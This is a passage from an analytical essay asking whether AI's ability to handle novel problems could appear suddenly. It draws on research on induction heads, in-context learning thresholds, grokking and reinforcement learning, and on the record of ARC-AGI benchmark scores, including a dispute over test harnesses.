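The AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further and rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in an AI's capabilities.) Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and evolution could make only small changes to the next generation's genes. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers, by contrast, already keep what a network has learned after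 each round of training, so a new mechanism would have no comparable waste to eliminate.

That seems mostly right about training. But developers usually freeze a language model before they release it, so most of what it works out for users is lost. Pope's numbers also make his history look more certain than it is. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that a trait that sets modern humans apart need not be what started the change. Chihuahuas are tamer than wolves, but that doesn't mean their ancestors were unusually tame before domestication. Likewise, humans may have become good at absorbing culture because they already had a lot of it.

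Inherited culture can't explain everything either. When Nicaragua brought deaf children together in schools in the late 1970s, they had no common sign language, but within a few years they had created one with its own grammar. Byrnes sees this as evidence that the brain can invent knowledge as well as absorb it. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed off for thousands of years with no new data, could build science from nothing as humans did. Nobody has run that experiment, but humans and language models do learn differently, since children can create a language from very little while models start with more text than anyone could read.

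The part of the evolutionary argument that survives is that a small change in design can have very large effects, especially near a threshold. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thinks that simple changes could probably have made apes much better at culture, but asks why AI developers would overlook the equivalent changes to their own systems. Unlike evolution, developers are constantly looking for such changes. We also can't tell from the comparison with apes how many changes there were, because brain size, speech, hands and the length of childhood all changed as humans evolved.

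### Learning for an hour and learning for a year

When people say AI lacks "sample efficiency", the ability to learn from few examples, they may mean finding the rule in a grid puzzle, learning to drive, settling into a new job, or spotting the trick in a hard proof. A teenager can learn to drive in under 100 hours, whereas self-driving cars have needed millions, but the teenager has also spent 16 years watching things move, which would count as priors in Chollet's formula. The teenager is mostly reusing old knowledge, while the puzzle solver has to form a new rule and the new employee has to remember hundreds of small facts for months. One mechanism might improve all of these abilities, but the shared name isn't evidence that it would.

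In 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed splitting fluid intelligence into short-run and long-run kinds. The short-run kind, or adaptation, is how well a system copes with something new on the spot. The long-run kind is how efficiently it keeps learning over a longer period. He thinks AI systems are relatively better at adaptation, and that people overestimate both kinds because the systems know so much.

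Current language models adapt using the context window, the limited amount of text they can consider at once, but their lasting knowledge is in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model could therefore get much better at working out rules from the text in its context window while its weights stayed frozen. A better way of updating weights might also let a model master a job over several months, even if it remained slow at puzzles.

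A person can also have one of these abilities without the other. In 1953, surgeons treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. He still scored normally on intelligence tests, but for the rest of his life he could hardly retain a new fact for more than a few minutes. Byrnes could reply that a healthy brain has both abilities because they evolved to work together, and that a good enough learning algorithm would supply both. He also doubts that a model could build new concepts on top of one another, as people do over years, by keeping notes in its context window instead of changing its weights.

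Long-run learning may need practice more than a new mechanism. Language models learn from trillions of words and then from millions of fairly short exercises, few of which require them to learn anything over several days. Greenblatt doubts that this lack of practice explains much, because he thinks people who had only done eight-hour school projects would probably manage a year-long one after a difficult start. But some students who have written only short essays struggle badly with their first long paper. If lack of practice is the problem, developers could make steady progress by lengthening the exercises, though each attempt at a month-long task takes a long time and may teach the model very little.

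This makes the first step of the jump argument, that one ingredient is missing, less clear. The ingredient that would help an AI solve a five-minute ARC-AGI-2 puzzle may not be the one that would help it learn a profession. After a breakthrough in adaptation, AI could jump ahead on novelty tests and still need a lot of training to learn new skills. Each ability could even be missing a single ingredient of its own, with the two discoveries coming years apart.

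Progress can still look sudden when many ingredients are missing. Suppose a job requires five independent abilities, and an AI system has a 50% chance of managing each. It will succeed at the whole job about 3% of the time. Perfecting one ability raises this only to about 6%, and perfecting four raises it to 50%. Perfecting the fifth raises it to 100%, so the last improvement looks like the breakthrough even though it was no larger than the others. Tests of the separate abilities would have shown the earlier progress, and employers could have used the system sooner by having people do the parts it was bad at.

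## Can the ability to learn new tasks switch on suddenly in a neural network?

Step 2 of the jump argument holds only if the missing ingredient arrives all at once. Researchers can look for this on a small scale by saving copies of a neural network throughout its training and testing each one. The ability they have studied most in this way is in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the network's weights. Given a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, a language model will usually supply the French, even without being told to translate. This ability is related to fluid abstraction but less demanding, since the model may have seen plenty of translation in training and only has to work out that translation is wanted.

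### A copying trick that appears early

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since a model that uses the preceding text well should predict later tokens better.

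In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4, and then stayed there. Before the change, the models gave the right token at most about 16% more probability late in a text than early on, and this rose to about 49%. The change also left a bump in the training curve, where prediction error, which normally falls more and more slowly, briefly fell faster. This happened nowhere else in training.

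Olsson and colleagues attribute the change to induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an induction head copies patterns with the help of another head in an earlier layer. The earlier head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head then searches those records for the current token, finds what followed it last time, and makes the model more likely to predict the same thing again. For example, once "Dursleys" has appeared in a story, the model can complete the name from its first few letters. But copying also made the models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" on the first page of *Harry Potter*, because until then "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley".

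There is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models. A one-layer transformer can't chain two heads together, and it showed no sudden change until the researchers altered it so that a single head could do both steps. Removing the induction heads from small models with only attention layers eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For the large models, the researchers had only about 15 saved copies of each and ran no removal experiments. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed learning from worked examples to a different set of heads, according to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025).

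Aoyama and colleagues also found that the timing is predictable. Training proceeds in updates, each based on a batch of passages, and induction heads form after roughly

574,000 ÷ (passages per batch^0.37 × tokens per passage^0.62)

updates. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, that is about 2,800 updates. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with what happened in models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and the size of the model made no significant difference. Repetition in the text affected how steeply the ability rose, but not when. An abrupt change therefore need not be a surprise, at least once people have seen it happen in other models.

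How suddenly a network learns can also depend on its design. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) examined how a small network learns the first step of the copying trick. With standard attention, error dropped discontinuously at around 300 training examples. With a simplified form called linear attention, error fell continuously, quickly at first and then more gradually.

A two-layer model and a 13-billion-weight model ended up with nearly the same in-context learning score, which may be the most telling result for step 2. The larger model predicted every token better, but it gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. So although this ability switched on suddenly in both models, it explains little of the difference between a toy model and a useful system.

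### From memorizing tasks to learning them

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) looked for something less narrow than copying and closer to a general ability to learn. They made thousands of tasks from a standard collection of handwritten digits, each time mixing the pixels in a new random way and shuffling which label went with which digit. The network saw up to 100 labeled images from one task and had to label each new image as it came.

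The outcome depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the network memorized them and got no better as it saw more examples. With more, it used the examples to recognize which training task it was facing, but this didn't help with new ones. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned tasks it had never seen, including tasks made from pictures of clothing. A simpler network that saw only one image at a time never made this transition, and the number of tasks it could memorize grew in proportion to its size.

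The switch was sharp on the digits. When Kirsch and colleagues repeated the training with different random starting points, nearly every network either clearly memorized or clearly generalized. Some runs began to generalize at around 6,000 tasks, and all of them did with many more tasks. But the transition was much smoother when the training tasks came from pictures of clothing.

The network's performance also jumped during training, but this jump was easy to remove. The network typically made almost no progress for about 35,000 steps before its error fell sharply. When the researchers gave it something easy to memorize first, by keeping the labels in the same order for part of each batch, the plateau disappeared and the network moved smoothly from memorizing to learning. Training on a mix of problem types can also shorten the plateau. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context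 Learning* (2026) describes experiments by Kim and colleagues in which networks trained on several families of equations at once left the plateau sooner than networks trained on each family separately.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used tasks simple enough to compare the network's answers with the best possible ones. Each task was defined by eight hidden multipliers. The prompt gave examples, each containing eight numbers and their weighted total plus some noise, and the network had to predict the total for a new set of numbers. A network that had only memorized its training tasks would assume that the multipliers came from one of them, whereas ridge regression, a standard statistical method, works for any multipliers.

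The researchers varied the number of recipes in training and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Longer training on the same recipes made the network behave more like the memorizer below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though memorizing would still have given lower error on the training tasks. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096, perhaps because it had less room to memorize.

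Performance on new recipes improved smoothly across this threshold, although the effect of further training reversed there. The network began to beat the memorizer at around 64 recipes and matched ridge regression at around 32,768, or 512 times as many. Raventós and colleagues expect a truly sudden transition only as the number of examples of each recipe approaches infinity.

They also found that doubling the number of multipliers only roughly doubled the threshold, even though the space of possible recipes grew exponentially. But the new recipes came from the same distribution as the training recipes. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained networks on recipes from only one region of the space and tested them on the opposite side. The networks were far from solving problems unlike any they had met before, because they succeeded only when the training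 region extended about 120 degrees from its center. On a globe, a region that size would cover three-quarters of the surface.

### Why the switch happens

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains these transitions as a competition between memorizing and generalizing. Networks favor the strategy that fits the data better, but they also favor simpler strategies, and memorizing gets more complicated with every added task. The paper models a network's answer as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. This model reproduced the behavior of transformers almost perfectly in three settings, without access to their weights.

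A weighted average of this kind can shift abruptly even when its causes change smoothly. For example, if the log-odds in favor of generalizing rise steadily from −5 to 5 as a developer adds tasks, the weight on generalizing rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, and almost half of that rise happens in the middle fifth of the log-odds range.

A network can also lose the ability to generalize after learning it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small networks to continue sequences in which each symbol depended only on the one before. Each sequence followed one of a fixed number of rule tables. With few tables, the network memorized them and gradually refined its memorization. With many, it switched abruptly to a general method that relied on an induction head. With an intermediate number, it learned the general method first, then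 lost it as slower memorizing circuits caught up. With still more tables, the network lacked the capacity to memorize them all, so it kept the general method.

### Grokking

The most famous sudden change in a neural network is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to get new cases right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as hours wrap around at 12. They represented each number by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out the structure from the equations alone. In their best-known example, a network was trained on half of the 9,312 possible division problems. It answered these almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but it barely improved on the other half until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to master them.

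On an ordinary axis, this improvement would stretch over most of the run. It looks sudden on a chart whose axis goes up in powers of ten. The delay was also sensitive to the amount of data. On another task, when the network trained on about a quarter to a third of the equations, removing one percentage point of the data made it take 40–50% longer to generalize. With larger training sets, performance on training problems and new ones tended to rise together. For some operations, the networks never generalized, even with 95% of the equations.

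Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the idea that grokking is a race between memorizing and generalizing. They compared how long networks took to memorize random answers with how long they took to learn division. Larger networks memorize faster. By the fitted formula, a network whose capacity is 2.5 times what the data requires needs about 1,030 passes through the data to memorize it, while one with 5 times the required capacity needs about 110. Small networks learned the rule before they could finish memorizing, so they generalized with no delay. Larger ones memorized first and generalized only after a long delay. The formula also predicted that no network would grok consistently on datasets above a certain size, and experiments supported this.

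Grokking depends partly on the training conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic-like tasks where it is best known.

These transitions are mostly real and not created by the choice of metric, and *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) treats this as well established. But they may follow gradual changes that performance doesn't reveal. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) studied networks that saw each example only once and found that useful internal features built up gradually before performance suddenly improved. This only partly supports the view that progress is gradual, because the early versions would have had no commercial value.

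A more basic limitation of the grokking analogy is that a network that finally learns division has learned one rule, and nothing suggests that it will learn the next one any faster.

### Sudden learning in larger models

Large language models usually see most of their training text only once, so it wasn't obvious that they would grok. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They found delayed improvements on math, programming and general knowledge, but these came at different times for different groups of questions. Each group's improvement looked sharp, but it would have looked sharp whatever the cause, because the researchers grouped questions by when the model began to answer them consistently.

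A clearer jump comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 4 billion weights on a family of programming puzzles in an invented notation. The model initially failed every puzzle, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to strengthen. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before switching to rewarding only perfect programs. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

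The training method helps explain why the ability appeared suddenly. The model made 16 attempts at each puzzle, and learned only when some succeeded and others failed. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, only about one puzzle in 600 will produce any success. At a 1% chance, about one in seven will, and at 10%, about four in five. Each improvement makes the next one come faster, so we should expect a long period of little progress followed by rapid improvement.

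Developers can often shorten the wait. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several more elaborate training methods on a problem their model had never solved, and all of them failed. The model succeeded once they added easier versions of the problem to its training, without changing the learning method. This counts against the missing-ingredient claim, because the model had failed for lack of suitable practice.

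The models also did not generalize very far. In separate tests with simulations of bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of familiar skills, but remained weak on problems that required a qualitatively different approach. Those are the problems where fluid abstraction would matter most.

### From one training run to the next model

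Several theories explain how sudden gains in individual skills can add up to smooth progress. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that networks learn many separate skills, each of which they either have or lack, starting with the most commonly needed. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) and *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derive the same pattern for simplified networks, showing that the networks learn each part at its own moment while their total error falls smoothly.

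Suppose the need for each skill falls with the square of its rank, so that the second is needed a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often. The first skill will then account for 61% of all uses, the tenth for 0.6% and the hundredth for 0.006%. Learning the first will visibly reduce the error, but the effect of learning the hundredth will be too small to see. Induction heads fit this pattern well. They exploit repetition, which is so common in text that models learn to use it early, and learning it produces the one visible bump in the error curve.

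Fluid abstraction could cause a broad jump only if it were an exception, a skill that is useful almost everywhere but that models learn late in training. The programming puzzles show how this could happen. If partial versions of a skill earn no reward, a model may never learn it, however useful the complete version would be. A developer who then found the right kind of partial credit might see a sudden improvement. This is the best support for step 2 in these experiments, although it comes from one family of puzzles.

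A jump within a training run is also different from a jump between successive frontier models. Large models acquire induction heads in the first 1–2% of training, so every finished model has them and the transition never shows up between releases. Experiments that vary the number of training tasks are a better guide to jumps between releases because they compare finished networks. If two successive models fell on either side of a threshold like the one Kirsch and colleagues found with digits, only the newer one could learn new tasks. If ability instead grew as it did in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, a developer who doubled the variety of tasks with each release would need nine releases to get from the first signs of generalizing to full ability. Nobody knows which case is closer to real language models, partly because there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a large body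 of text.

Both experiments probably exaggerate how sudden such a change would be, because their tasks have so much in common. A network that finds the statistical method for solving one recipe can solve them all. No such method is known for unfamiliar problems in the world, and a system might become good at some of them long before others. Even the network that learned to learn from digits was at first a weak general learner. After 99 examples, it labeled 62% of clothing pictures correctly but only 19% of small color photographs, where guessing would have scored 10%. When Kirsch and colleagues supplied it with features from a network already trained on photographs, its score on the photographs rose to about 45%. How much it could learn therefore still depended on what it already knew, even though it had acquired its new way of learning quite suddenly.

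## What does the record of novelty tests show?

Researchers who train a small network know everything it was trained on, but outsiders testing commercial models don't, so they have to rely on problems the developers can't have prepared for. ARC-AGI, a test of this kind, has about six years of results. Counting from each version's release, developers took about five years to pass 85% on version 1, at most 15 months on version 2, and less than six months on version 3. This could mean that AI systems' ability to handle novelty is improving faster and faster, but the test conditions also changed over that period, and developers had more and more reason to care about the scores.

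### Six years of grid puzzles

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first public contest. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search. It combined hand-written operations, such as reflecting a grid or cropping it to a single object. Most entrants used this method for the next three years, and the record rose slowly to 33%.

In 2024 many entrants switched to neural networks, and the record reached 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Other accounts give 53.5%, which was the best score from a team that published its method. Large language models scored only about as well as these entries, even though they competed on a separate leaderboard that allowed about 1,000 times as much computation.

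OpenAI's o3 pulled ahead of all of them two weeks later. According to Chollet's summary, quoted in Willison (2024), OpenAI had trained this preview version on the public practice puzzles. It solved 75.7% of the private ones within a $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Since 172 is about 7.4 doublings, each doubling added only about 1.6 percentage points on average.

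OpenAI never released that system to customers. Four months later, ARC Prize's blog published an analysis of the o3 that OpenAI did release, a different model that used less computation. That model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, no better than the contest entries of 2024.

Version 2 set scores back almost to zero. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. Commercial models did better at higher prices. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had measured 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with software from a company called Poetiq, reached 54% at about $30 a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores, shows three model families scoring 89% or more by the end of July 2026.

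Contest entries caught up in December 2026, when four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize runs the entries without internet access, so they can't consult a commercial model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. Entrants can still use commercial models beforehand to make practice puzzles, so the $50 doesn't cover all the computing behind the 91.25%.

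| Date | System | Version | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best contest entry | 1 | 20% | Offline |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 1 | 55.5% | Offline |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 1 | 75.7% | Under $10,000 in total |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 1 | 87.5% | 172 times the computation |
| April 2025 | Released o3 | 1 | 53% | Medium setting |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | 2 | 24.03% | $0.20 a puzzle |
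| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 37.6% | $2.20 a puzzle |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 2 | 54% | About $30 a puzzle |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 2 | 92.5% | Commercial model |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 2 | 95.8% | Commercial model |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | 2 | 91.25% | Offline |

Version 1 has little left to measure. Ten models from three companies all scored exactly 98.5% on it, which suggests that the last few puzzles are ambiguous or contain mistakes.

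### How the methods work

Unlike program search, test-time training, the method behind the rise of 2024, changes the solver itself. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The software hides each pair in turn and trains a neural network to predict it from the other two, which makes three exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids in all eight possible ways makes 24, and recoloring each of those in ten different ways makes 240. After training briefly on these, the network attempts the real question. The software then discards the changes to the network before the next puzzle.

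The winners of the 2025 contest, who NVIDIA says are its researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, did this with a fairly small language model of 4 billion weights. They had first trained it on many artificial puzzles.

A refinement loop has a model correct its own mistakes. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes Poetiq's version, in which the model writes a program for the puzzle, and the surrounding software runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. The software then combines the answers from several independent runs. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on version 2 from 31% to 54%, at more than 30 times the cost per puzzle. The method needs a way to check results, which the examples in a grid puzzle provide.

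Models such as o3 do much of this without outside software. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. Given a new puzzle, they can write out a possible rule, find that it fails on the second example, and try another.

These methods all adapt to each puzzle after seeing it, which researchers call test-time adaptation. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that don't do this still performed poorly on version 1 in March 2026, after more than six years of growth in training data and computation. This is the best evidence in the record for the missing-ingredient claim, because test-time adaptation solved puzzles that more of the same training did not.

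But test-time adaptation developed in stages. Program search was already a crude form of it in 2020. In 2022 researchers found that language models reason better when prompted to write out their steps, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do this. Each stage was useful before the next one arrived, as the gradual view predicts.

Gains from different methods also seem to accumulate. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe a program-search system with no neural network. It looks for the shortest programs that reproduce the examples, spends about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each puzzle, and solves 13.33% of the public version 2 set. When they combined it with the 2025 winners' network, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with 24.03% for the network alone. So the two methods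 solved partly different puzzles, which would be odd if both were imperfect versions of one mechanism.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in five months

ARC Prize released version 3, the series of games without instructions, on March 25, 2026. The best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Much simpler systems had done better in a trial contest the year before. The winner, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%, although on only three hidden games. It used a small network that learned which actions changed the screen and used that to guide its exploration.

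On ARC Prize's list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on July 9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on July 24. On September 2, ARC Prize added Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35% and OpenAI's GPT-6 at 99.95%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.46% six weeks later, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. Among OpenAI's models alone, the score jumped 92 points in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Including Anthropic's and Google's models makes the jump smaller, but most of it remains.

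The scoring formula made the AIs' early scores look worse than their play was. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI used, then squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets cut off. Later levels count for more, and a player who fails a level never reaches the next. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

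As a rough model, suppose an AI has the same chance of solving each level it reaches, and plays the levels it solves as efficiently as the human baseline. Its average score would be 0.8% with a 10% chance per level, 7% with a 40% chance, 69% with a 90% chance, and 96% with a 99% chance. Improving from 10% to 40% would therefore barely change the score, while improving from 40% to 90% would look like a breakthrough. The assumption about efficiency is reasonable because ARC Prize found that leading models usually play a game about as efficiently as people do once they work out how it operates. Measured by the chance of solving each level, the improvement between July and September was still very fast.

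ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games also needs careful reading. It means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI made that estimate while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just solved well-known open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. It blamed the harness, the software used to run the model on the games. ARC Prize had kept the harness minimal, with no tools and the same short prompt for every model, reasoning that a truly general system would not need outside help. But after every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters,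 it dropped the oldest parts too. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn.

OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote a sixth as much text.

These figures can't be compared with the 7.8% on ARC Prize's list, which comes from a harder private set. The claim in The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is unsupported for the same reason, because it compares Sol's 38.3% on public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on private ones. The same article reports that Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. He ruled out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can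 use. ARC Prize now publishes results both with its standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" that uses each company's own way of managing memory.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Private | 70.3% | 100% |

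The choice of harness even changes which model comes first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the maximum level, 17.5% at the low level, and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. A likely reason it scored higher with no reasoning than with a little is that a model with no private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard harness largely measures whether a model writes good notes to itself.

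People need that ability for long projects, but it differs from working out an unfamiliar game. A person taking the test also doesn't forget every thought between moves.

The newer model was responsible for somewhere between 60% and 85% of the rise from Sol's 7.8% in July to Astra's 99.9% in September, depending on whether we count the change of model or the change of harness first. With the standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points more than Sol, and changing the harness then added 37. If we change the harness first, and assume that it would have tripled Sol's score on the private games as it did on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 22%, and the newer model would account for the remaining 77 points or so.

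### What the older models could already do

Other people got far higher scores from the July models by building harnesses specifically for these games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, without any change to its weights. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several similar systems from the same month that scored 99% or more. One of them cost only $400 to run.

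ARC Prize had good reasons to keep such results off its official list. Developers can study the public games, which are also easier. In an early trial, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. A harness contains some of its designer's understanding of the problem, which may not apply to other games.

Even so, these results weaken the case that GPT-6 Astra contained a wholly new mechanism. In July, models could already write down the rules of an unfamiliar game and plan with them, provided that someone's software instructed them to. By September, a model did something similar by itself on private games. The foundation had predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning had.

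### Astra's notes

With the standard harness, Astra chose what to write down for its next turn, and ARC Prize published some of these notes. In one game with extending arms of different colors, a plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colors, and the other numbers are the lengths to set, in order. In another game, one short line records the turn number, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and which way it is facing. Astra made up this shorthand as it played and adapted it to each game.

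The notes are compact models of how a game works. They resemble Chollet's program-centric abstraction, the kind that deals in exact structures. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra went beyond notes and wrote programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. Another program compared its predictions with what happened.

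This is close to the ability that the jump argument depends on, since the model formed new concepts for an unfamiliar situation and used them to plan. It is less clear that the ability was new, because ARC Prize had seen similar notes from earlier models. Astra's notes stood out for their precision and density. The notes also don't prove that the shorthand caused the success, since Astra did best when it could keep its private reasoning, which outsiders can't read.

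Its action counts are the most direct evidence of efficient learning. With the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median person. If anything, this comparison favors people, because the median covers only players who completed the level. But the run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 to $18. In Chollet's terms, Astra needed less experience than a person, but we don't know how much it relied on priors, because OpenAI has not said how many similar games it trained Astra on.

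### Reasoning or coverage?

That unknown also affects the grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that reasoning models' performance still depended on how well their training covered the subject. The foundation later found that when it gave Gemini 3 grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colors, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors that ARC-AGI puzzles use. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training.

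A developer can produce such coverage without seeing the hidden puzzles. A model invents new puzzles in the same style and solves them, software checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times can cover so many of the possible puzzles that few hidden ones remain unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, intentionally or not.

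Small models trained from scratch are evidence on the other side, because they contain no knowledge of the world. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with only 7 million weights, which revises its answer repeatedly and solves about 45% of version 1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that does about as well on the public puzzles after 90 minutes of training on one graphics card. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights that scored 35.69% on the version 2 public leaderboard in 2026, more than the winner of the previous year's contest.

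So a system can solve many of these puzzles without training on internet text. But most of these small models did train on ARC's practice puzzles, and Vakde notes that every concept in the public test puzzles also appears in the practice set. Their training covers one tiny subject well, which is compatible with the foundation's finding. The clearest exception is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, which trains only on the puzzle it is solving and looks for the most compact description of the examples. It solves 20% to 34% of version 1 with no earlier training, which is hard to explain by coverage.

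However, CompressARC falls to about 4% on version 2, and the 7-million-weight network falls to about 8%, so both do poorly on puzzles that combine several rules. They also can only do grid puzzles. This counts against Chollet's early suggestion that a program able to solve ARC at human level could learn a wide range of everyday tasks, although none of them reached human level.

Coverage is a weaker explanation for version 3. ARC Prize released only 25 games and kept 110 private, with deliberately different rules. The designers judged two games too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Developers might still have trained their models on thousands of small games with similar grids and controls. That would have taught the models how to explore games in general, which is arguably what the test is meant to measure.

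Finding the rule in a finished set of examples, as version 2 requires, seems to be partly separate from deciding what to try without any examples, as version 3 requires. If a single ability explained all these scores, models that did well on version 2 should also have done well on version 3, but ARC Prize's list shows large exceptions. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 but 2.55% on version 3. A DeepSeek model scored 78.1% and 5.81%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 scored only 61.4% on version 2 but did better than both on version 3, with 10.05%. Differences in memory settings may explain some of these gaps. The formula for version 3 also exaggerates them by pushing weak results toward zero, but it can't reverse the order of Grok and the other two.

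The open contest for version 3 suggests that much of the second ability came from better general models. The team that won the first interim prize in the summer used an agent that ran on an open model with 27 billion weights (ARC Prize, 2026). It credited improvements in such models and said that hand-made tools had made its results worse. Another prizewinner had its best run with all its extra components switched off. By December, Tufa Labs, whose explorer had scored 12.58% in the trial contest, had won the full contest with 72.56%, on different games and without internet access.

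## Did other capabilities jump when novelty scores did?

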